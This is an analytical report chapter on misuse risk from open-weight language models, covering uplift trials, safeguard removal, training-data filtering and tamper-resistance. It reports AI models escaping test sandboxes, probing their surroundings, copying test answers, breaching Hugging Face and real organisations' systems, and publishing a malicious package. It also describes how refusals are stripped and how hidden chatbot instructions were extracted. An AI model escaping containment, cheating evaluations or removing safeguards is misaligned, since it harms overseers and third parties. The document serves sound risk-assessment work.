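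There is plenty of evidence that unsafe versions of language models exist, but much less about how people use them. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose makers had altered the weights to stop them refusing requests. NPR puts the 2024 figure at about 600. The total is a poor measure of harm, since many entries may be versions of the same few models. People also have legitimate reasons to want them. Security researchers use them, and police might use them to simulate a terrorist attack.

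NPR's evidence of harmful use is largely what users wrote about themselves. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI what explosives it would take to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended Heretic, a free program that removes them. These posts show interest in harmful use but do not show that anyone was harmed, and the first does not name a model.

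*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher's demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This is good evidence that such models will respond to terrible requests, but it is not a case of misuse, and an answer may be wrong or add nothing to what is in a textbook.

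### Criminal and state hackers

Criminals sell one another chatbots whose names rarely reveal the underlying model. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks extracted the hidden instructions from two chatbots sold as "WormGPT". One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the other on Grok, xAI's closed model. Counting every criminal chatbot as misuse of an open-weight model would therefore overstate that misuse.

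Investigators can sometimes identify the model from the malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed government officials a program called LameHug. CERT-UA attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent requests to an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba and ran the commands it returned. Investigators could identify the model because the program contacted it by name through Hugging Face. If the hackers had used a private copy to write their commands in advance, the malware would probably have contained no sign of the model.

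In November 2025, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of state hacking, this one involving its closed model, Claude. It reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic could describe the operation step by step because the hackers were using its own service. It also closed their accounts.

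### Kimi K3 and harm that nobody intended

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security announced that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, during a test of its hacking ability. A configuration error had left the sandbox connected to the internet (The Next Web, 2026). Kimi K3 probed its surroundings, found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and fetched the test answers from there without attacking anyone.

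The sandbox came with Inspect, a free testing toolkit from the UK's AISI. Frontier Security blamed a flaw in it, as well as missing safeguards in the model. AISI called the company's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, saying that users have to configure Inspect themselves and that AISI publishes instructions for this. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Both accounts could be true if the defaults allowed some internet access and the instructions explained how to prevent it.

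*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, as saying that the lack of safeguards made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident is weak support for that, since copying answers from a public website takes little skill. The direct tests by UK AISI and CAISI are better evidence of its ability and placed it well below the best closed models. But Kimi K3 did take a route its testers had not meant to leave open, and it could do the same at a business that runs it carelessly, where more than a test result could be at stake.

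Closed models did more damage in similar tests that summer:

| Model | How it reached outside systems | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Sandbox left connected to the internet | Copied test answers from GitHub |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Used at least three previously unknown security flaws | Got into Hugging Face's internal data and credentials |
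| Several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5 | Outside tester's environment set up wrongly | Entered real organisations' systems; in one case read a live database and published a malicious software package |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Outside tester's environment set up wrongly | Altered a company's internal systems |

The details of the OpenAI break-in come from 衡宇 and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the models, like Kimi K3, were trying to cheat on a test. MacCarthy concludes from such cases that open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways. Frontier Security responds, according to The Next Web, that the American models were either unreleased or had their safeguards deliberately lowered for testing, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3. That is a fair point about exposure, but the results give no reason to think Kimi K3 is more reckless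 than the other models.

The developers also differed in what they could check afterwards. Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its cyber tests for similar events, which is how it found its own. Moonshot AI has no such records for copies of Kimi K3 that other people run, so it would learn that one had entered a stranger's network only if the operator or the victim noticed and reported it. Accidents with open models are therefore likely to be under-reported even when nobody tries to hide them.

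### How misuse comes to light

Closed providers can publish reports of the misuse they detect, whereas misuse of a downloaded model is discovered only through victims, investigators or seized equipment, or because the people responsible talk about it. Abuse images are unusually visible because offenders share both the images and the models, and the IWF employs people to look for them. But the IWF says it cannot see much of what people keep on offline devices or send through encrypted networks. Misuse is even harder to identify in phishing emails or instructions for making a weapon, since the text need not show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

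Comparing the number of known cases for open and closed models can therefore be misleading. Suppose providers detect half of all serious misuse of closed models, while outsiders detect one in a hundred cases involving open models. Ten known cases of each would then mean 20 real cases for closed models and 1,000 for open ones. If outsiders detected one open case in four, ten known cases would mean only 40 real ones. Nobody knows the true detection rates. Providers' reports are also incomplete, because companies can report only the misuse they notice and may choose not to publish all of it.

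These gaps matter less for sexual imagery, because undetected cases could only add to an already large total. The documented cases show that open image models cause frequent harm here, where the equipment is cheap and the skills are easy to learn. They are much weaker evidence that open models will cause frequent harm through crimes that require money or expertise.

For rare disasters, the lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety. If open models as capable as Kimi K3 led to one catastrophic attack every twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in the little over four months since its weights became public would be about 98%. The chance of seeing none in three years would still be 86%. Open language models have been around for longer than that, but the early ones were far less capable, so their lack of catastrophes is little evidence that the models people can download now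 are safe.

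## How can a developer measure what a release adds?

People may use a new model to do harm that they would otherwise have done with an older one, as with the celebrity deepfakes made with Flux. To know what a release would add, a developer therefore has to compare the harm people could do with the new model to the harm they could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this difference marginal risk and define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that correctly describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia describes it just as well. This definition excludes accidents, so a developer has to consider them separately.

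### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. The table applies the method's six steps to spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a specific person. The gang in the last column is invented.

| Step | What the developer works out | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | A small gang emails accounts staff, posing as their boss, to get a payment approved |
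| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without the new model | Gangs already write such emails by hand or with older models |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, a second signature on large payments |
| Evidence of added risk | What the new model changes, given those risks and defences | Whether its emails fool more people, or cost less to produce, than the ones gangs send now |
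| Ease of defending | How far defenders can adapt, perhaps with the same model | Better filters, or a phone call to the boss before paying |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | That filters catch AI-written emails as often as human ones; that running costs don't fall sharply |

Collecting evidence of added risk is the hardest part, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Suppose a gang switches from an older open model to a new one to write its scam emails, and the share of people who click rises from 12% to 13%. The new model also researches each target by itself, which cuts the cost of an email from $5 to 50 cents. With $1,000, the gang used to send 200 emails and get 24 clicks, and now it sends 2,000 and gets 260. A developer that tested only how persuasive the emails were would miss nearly all of the increase. The extra clicks may still not earn the gang much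 more money if its victims phone their boss to check before paying.

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The spear phishing study, for example, did not cover existing defences or give evidence of added risk. None of the six is enough on its own to show that open models had made matters worse, though that doesn't make them wrong. The studies had also examined different steps, which helps explain why people on opposite sides of the debate could each cite research.

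They also applied the method themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from fake intimate images, because people can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and defences are weak. They found little marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws, but that judgement relied partly on the absence of any known case of attackers using open models this way, and on an assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. Open models can now build complete attacks unaided, so a developer would have to redo the analysis.

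Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

### Who gains most

A release adds least for attackers who already have something as good, such as a government that can train its own model. It may add a lot for a novice who has only a search engine. Many governments fall between the two. Zhang, who devised the attacker profiles described earlier, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

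A small proportional improvement in one user's ability can add more risk than a large one in another's. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The novice becomes five times as likely to succeed and the expert only one and a half times, but a hundred attempts by experts would produce ten extra successes, while a hundred by novices would produce fewer than one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use AI agents to test far more biological designs than before. Nearly all the trials below recruited novices, so they are poor evidence about experts.

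### Trials on paper

To measure uplift, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how they do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, run by a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. The team recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, with language models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models were leading closed ones from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

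Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and expert virologists 22%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

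On most tests, the best model did better alone than when a novice used it, which suggests that participants were not getting everything they could from it. About 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Models made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people using them scored 53% and those without them scored 58%. Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the key method. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that models had less to contribute because nobody had to search for the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. If the result holds, much of the measured uplift came from finding the right source, and a better library would have reduced that uplift.

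The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains a similar result for written work. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus from its genetic material).

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on a much larger scale. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for a fictional attacker to carry out. Some worked from scratch with an unreleased model, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved a model.

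The team decided in advance what would count as material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised existing plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the science. A developer with a laxer rule might have reached a different conclusion from the same scores.

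Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content moderation, and a repeat test found no material uplift. A developer publishing weights could use the same training, but users could turn off the moderation.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models that help novices with written tasks also help them carry out experiments. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a working laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which materials to use. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process for making a virus from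 its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that the models were useless. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly less likely) to 2.62.

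The other laboratory trial with published figures had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who did not. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large favouring the ChatGPT group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI reports that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gives no numbers.

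A large gain on written tests may be smaller in laboratory work. Experts write most test questions, in technical language, and a novice may not know how to ask such questions or notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and people using them requested the right materials no more often than people without them. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which a video may convey better than text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one.

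A practical project also fails if any one stage fails. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of growing the cells, a 20% chance of assembling the DNA and a 50% chance of producing the virus. The chance of completing all three is 6%. A model that raises the chance of growing the cells to 75% brings the total to 7.5%, while one that raises the chance of assembling the DNA to 60% brings it to 18%. Help with the weakest stage therefore matters most, and an average score across many written questions may not show whether a model provides it.

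These results are also getting old. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. A developer can't assume that a model published now would add as little as mid-2025 models did.

### Compared with what?

The control groups in these trials worked without AI. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the laboratory's network, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues told people to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. This is a good way to measure what language models add beyond internet access, but it doesn't measure what one more model would add for people who can already download several others.

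A trial with three groups could measure how much existing open models add to the internet alone, and how much a new release adds beyond those models. One group would have only the internet, a second would also have the best existing open models, and a third would have the new model. If their success rates were 5%, 15% and 17%, the existing models would have added ten percentage points and the new release two more.

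Comparing results from different trials is harder. For most of their scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant science, while Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One team scored plans, and the other counted finished experiments. Zhang, who wrote the attacker profiles, points out that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. A developer can at least repeat the same trial, with the same kind of people and tasks, for each new model.

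#### Small steps that add up

Many developers would use existing open models as the baseline. Reflection AI did this for Beam, its first open-weight model, which it published in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

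This reasoning is sound for a single decision. If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, keeping Beam private would protect hardly anyone. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose novices succeed at some dangerous task 5% of the time without AI, and developers accept any release that adds less than three percentage points. Six releases that add two points each would all pass, and together they would raise the success rate to 17%, more than three times the original rate.

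Developers could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI or the best open model on an agreed date. Alternatively, a government body or a group of developers could review the cumulative change every year or so. The objection to a fixed baseline is that it makes the latest developer responsible for what earlier ones did. It can also overstate the danger if defences have improved since then, so any review would have to reassess defences too.

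Reporting both figures makes sense. The rise since the last release indicates how much harm withholding this model might prevent. The rise since the fixed date indicates how much extra protection society needs, and whether another small step would take the total past a limit. Neither figure determines who should stop when the total nears the limit, and competing companies find that hard to agree on.

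The cumulative figure is also much easier to measure. By a standard calculation, a trial needs more than 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 17%, but only about 100 in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 17%. A developer that runs a small trial comparing its new model with the last open one will probably find no significant difference, even if there is one.

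#### Closed models as the baseline

An open release can add risk even if attackers can already use closed models that are just as capable, because closed models come with refusals, monitoring and the threat of a ban. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but they still make misuse more laborious. Its experts needed ten minutes to get one model to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Some closed models are not available to the public at all. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability.

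Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. Novices easily got past such safeguards in a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, which supports that warning. A fair test would compare an open model with its safeguards removed against a closed model as outsiders can use it, including the refusals, the bans and the price. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with closed and open models. Tse and colleagues conclude that a given dangerous ability should trigger precautions sooner in an open model, because a closed model's provider can still prevent some of the misuse.

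#### Disasters too rare to observe

No trial can measure how a model changes the chance of a pandemic, since nobody can let volunteers carry out an attack. Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts' guesses about whether plans would work. Even trials that use a harmless substitute task have too few participants to rule out rare successes. If none of 100 novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which would matter a lot if thousands of people tried. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

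One approach is to measure each obstacle to a disaster separately. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that now make it very unlikely that a lone attacker could start an epidemic: identifying a suitable virus, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning the operation. For each barrier, GovAI proposes levels of AI ability that would indicate that the barrier was weakening. A developer can test for these levels without waiting for an attack, and Hong and colleagues' trial is already a rough test of the laboratory barrier.

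Combining the parts into an overall probability is much less reliable. If the estimate for each of three barriers could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. GovAI's analysis also covers only one route, and an attacker might take another. It names anthrax and state programmes as threats that need separate analyses.

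## How easily can others change a released model?

An uplift trial measures only the model that its participants used, but someone who downloads a model's weights can change the model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes can matter by modifying OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release. One of their tests included questions on each stage of making a biological weapon. The ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and taught it some biology, the model scored higher than the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts.

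A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns only how the model behaves when users don't modify it. To estimate misuse, it has to test the most dangerous derivative (modified version) that a realistic attacker could make. Considering only realistic attackers keeps the testing manageable. Someone with unlimited money could retrain almost any model to do almost anything, but would gain little from the release.

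In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that strips a model's safeguards in several ways and compares its dangerous abilities before and after. They ran it on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, and found that the gap between the published version and the most dangerous stripped version widened as the models got larger.

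Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model and a large one both refuse 90% of dangerous requests. When they do answer, the small model is right 20% of the time and the large one 70%. They give correct answers to only 2% and 7% of all dangerous requests, so both look fairly safe. If someone removes the refusals, those figures rise to 20% and 70%. A large model's low score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model was tested with its refusals in place.

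Some recent models refuse little even before anyone modifies them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 is designed to allow help with writing software exploits. Testing such models as released shows much of what an attacker would get from them, although further training could add skills.

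### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect material on the dangerous subject, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attack, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking.

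They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker getting past its safeguards.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Questions on each stage of making a biological weapon | Above the expert estimate, below o3, about level with the three open models |
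| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert score of 54%, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open models |
| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About level with o3, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
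| Professional-level hacking contests | Below o3, with a gain from retraining too small to distinguish from chance |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as every other model tested |

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models. The test results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

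The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, which an attacker could also have improved. The hacking result needs more caution. Retraining did little to improve hacking because the original model never refused the tasks and had already had a lot of training in using tools. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and later models have fewer of these weaknesses. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts with no special training, though on a different simulation.

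METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight adopted and one partly addressed. OpenAI's changes included correcting a test that had overestimated performance and adding training data closer to the protocol test on which its models were furthest from expert performance.

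OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" threshold. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, but not how close either model came to the threshold.

METR also noted that some people who might modify the model have larger budgets than the attacker OpenAI assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Without meaning any harm, the start-up could produce a more dangerous model than the assumed attacker could, and anyone could download it.

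### Which other developers have run such tests?

When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for fitting evaluations to the particular risks of open weights. It then applied them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

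Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small programming model with 32 billion weights. Meta did not test what malicious fine-tuning could do to the model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

A user who can't modify a model can download a version that somebody else has modified, so the assumption about skill does not justify the omission. CTC at West Point, a US centre that studies terrorism, found almost no guardrails on the modified versions it tried. In Meta's hacking tests, some models gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, and Meta suspected that safety training was the cause. A version without that training might have scored higher.

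Meta's conclusion may still be right. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking-contest problems with ten tries at each, and three open models already available solved between 7 and 11. But Meta has better evidence about the model it published than about the modified versions an attacker would choose.

Thinking Machines, an American company, has since run a test of this kind on Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained copies of Inkling and a smaller related model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these copies gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that it could not treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

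This test was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed refusals but did not try to build new skills. It represents an attacker with less money and patience. Thinking Machines also published its conclusion without the scores. Zhang observes that such secrecy may keep dangerous details from attackers but makes it harder for outsiders to check a test's quality or compare it with others.

### How much should a tester spend?

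Developers should base the size of the test on the money, time and skill in their attacker profile. The table below illustrates how that might work, but it is not a published standard.

| Assumed attacker | What they could do | What the tester should try |
|---|---|---|
| Has a few hundred dollars and uses ready-made software | Download a version that someone else has modified | The model with its refusals removed and common tools attached |
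| Can fine-tune models and has a few thousand dollars and a month | Train the model on public material | Several rounds of fine-tuning on the most relevant public material |
| Belongs to a group with specialists, $1 million and six months | Train for one kind of harm and make many attempts | A test on the scale of OpenAI's, with specially collected data |
| Works for a company or state with more than $10 million | Retrain extensively and restore knowledge the developer left out | As much of this as the developer can afford, plus a safety margin |

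Testers should test the model without refusals even for the least capable attacker in the table, for the same reason as with Code World Model. Higher budgets mainly determine how much skill testers should try to add to the model.

A tester can make up for some of the time they lack by paying for more chips. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 chip-hours. An attacker with 100 chips would need between four and five months to use them, while a tester with two weeks before a release would need about 1,000 chips to do the same amount of training. But more chips do not replace months of human effort, and attackers can use methods that other people invent after the release.

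Skill can make up for part of this. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI probably knew far more about training than most attackers do, but they listed several reasons their tests might underestimate what attackers could do. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

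Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking problem to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software can be much more likely to succeed than one attacking a live network. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries. On a private copy, the attacker has a more than 97% chance of at least one success in 367 attempts. On a live network, suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out. The attacker then has about a one in six chance of succeeding before being locked out, however much money they have. A developer testing for the first kind of attack should allow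 hundreds of attempts per task, and one testing for the second should penalise attempts that would set off an alarm.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. A developer can instead filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, is the main evidence that the protection from filtering can survive tampering. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the study as a collaboration with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford.

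Before training, the team used a filter with several stages to remove documents related to biological threats. The stages save computing power because a simple check can screen every document and pass only suspicious ones to a more careful check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents. Fortune (2025) reports that the team tested the models on safe stand-ins for dangerous information. The filtered models scored lower on these tests but did as well as unfiltered models on most other tasks.

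O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted thousands of steps of this training, on up to 300 million tokens of text. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples.) AISI considers filtering more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training. AISI helped to run the study, and both O'Brien and Casper worked on it and on the later review, so these assessments are not independent. AISI also cites work by Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones, which supports part of the finding.

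A serious weakness of filtering is that a model trained without the dangerous material can still use it when someone puts a textbook or scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did this effectively. A model connected to a search engine might find the text by itself. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained without material on a subject would search less well than a knowledgeable one, as is true of people, but they know of no test of this on large models. If they are right, filtering would still hinder novices, who don't know which papers to look for, much more than experts who already have the right ones.

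#### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their normal size. To test whether reducing these datasets had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology.

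This result conflicts less with *Deep Ignorance* than it seems to. A model trained on half of a dataset may still learn most of its facts, since the same fact often appears in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove the subject altogether. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Wallace and colleagues drew one mildly reassuring conclusion, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more biology text.

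Casper and colleagues think filtering's success depends on how developers do it and what they remove. It seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field. It has worked less well against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text, which a model can easily relearn. Thinking Machines suggests that biology is well suited to filtering because much of the subject consists of specific findings, such as which reagents work under which conditions, that a model can't easily deduce. The company also warns that a capable enough model might deduce some of the removed material.

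Hacking ability is harder to remove. A model that can find a security flaw to fix it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker, so a developer can hardly remove one ability without damaging the other. The companies that publish the strongest open models also have little commercial reason to try, because they compete largely on how well their models program.

### Removing knowledge after training

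Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that finds a gap in its filter may have to retrain the model from scratch. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a finished model. In "unlearning", they train it to lose a particular kind of knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, they try to make safeguards keep working after someone else trains the model further, for instance by simulating such attacks and adjusting the weights in response.

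Neither approach has yet produced strong protection. Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, and AISI says a few dozen examples can undo current fine-tuning defences in minutes. The best methods hold up longer, resisting several hundred fine-tuning steps according to Casper and colleagues, who draw on tests by people other than the inventors.

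Inventors often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Some of the difference from outside testers' results may come from counting examples rather than training steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. But outside testers also try different attacks and settings, and a defence can work in some of these tests and fail in others. Many inventors prepare their models for only a narrow range of attacks. The most durable methods have also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently, which would make a developer reluctant to use them.

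*Fool's Gold* (August 2026) describes a defence that uses decoys, so that someone who strips out a model's refusals gets false information in place of dangerous facts. The study covers three Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 122 billion weights. Before testing the defence on any model, the researchers checked that an undefended copy produced enough accurate harmful content once its refusals were removed. Without that check, a defence could appear to work on a model that was unable to produce accurate harmful content anyway.

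Decoys would make it harder for an attacker to tell whether tampering had worked, since the attacker would have to know the subject to notice a wrong answer. They could therefore work well against novices but badly against experts. Casper and colleagues point out that false beliefs planted in a model may not carry over to new questions, or may spread to related subjects where users need correct answers. Decoys could also mislead a security or biology researcher who removed the refusals for a good reason.

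Most tests of these defences also use only fine-tuning, though people can change a model in many other ways. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including merging two models, deleting some of the weights, and compressing the model. Nobody has yet thoroughly tested how well tamper-resistant models withstand a determined attacker who combines such changes.

### What does resistance cost an attacker?

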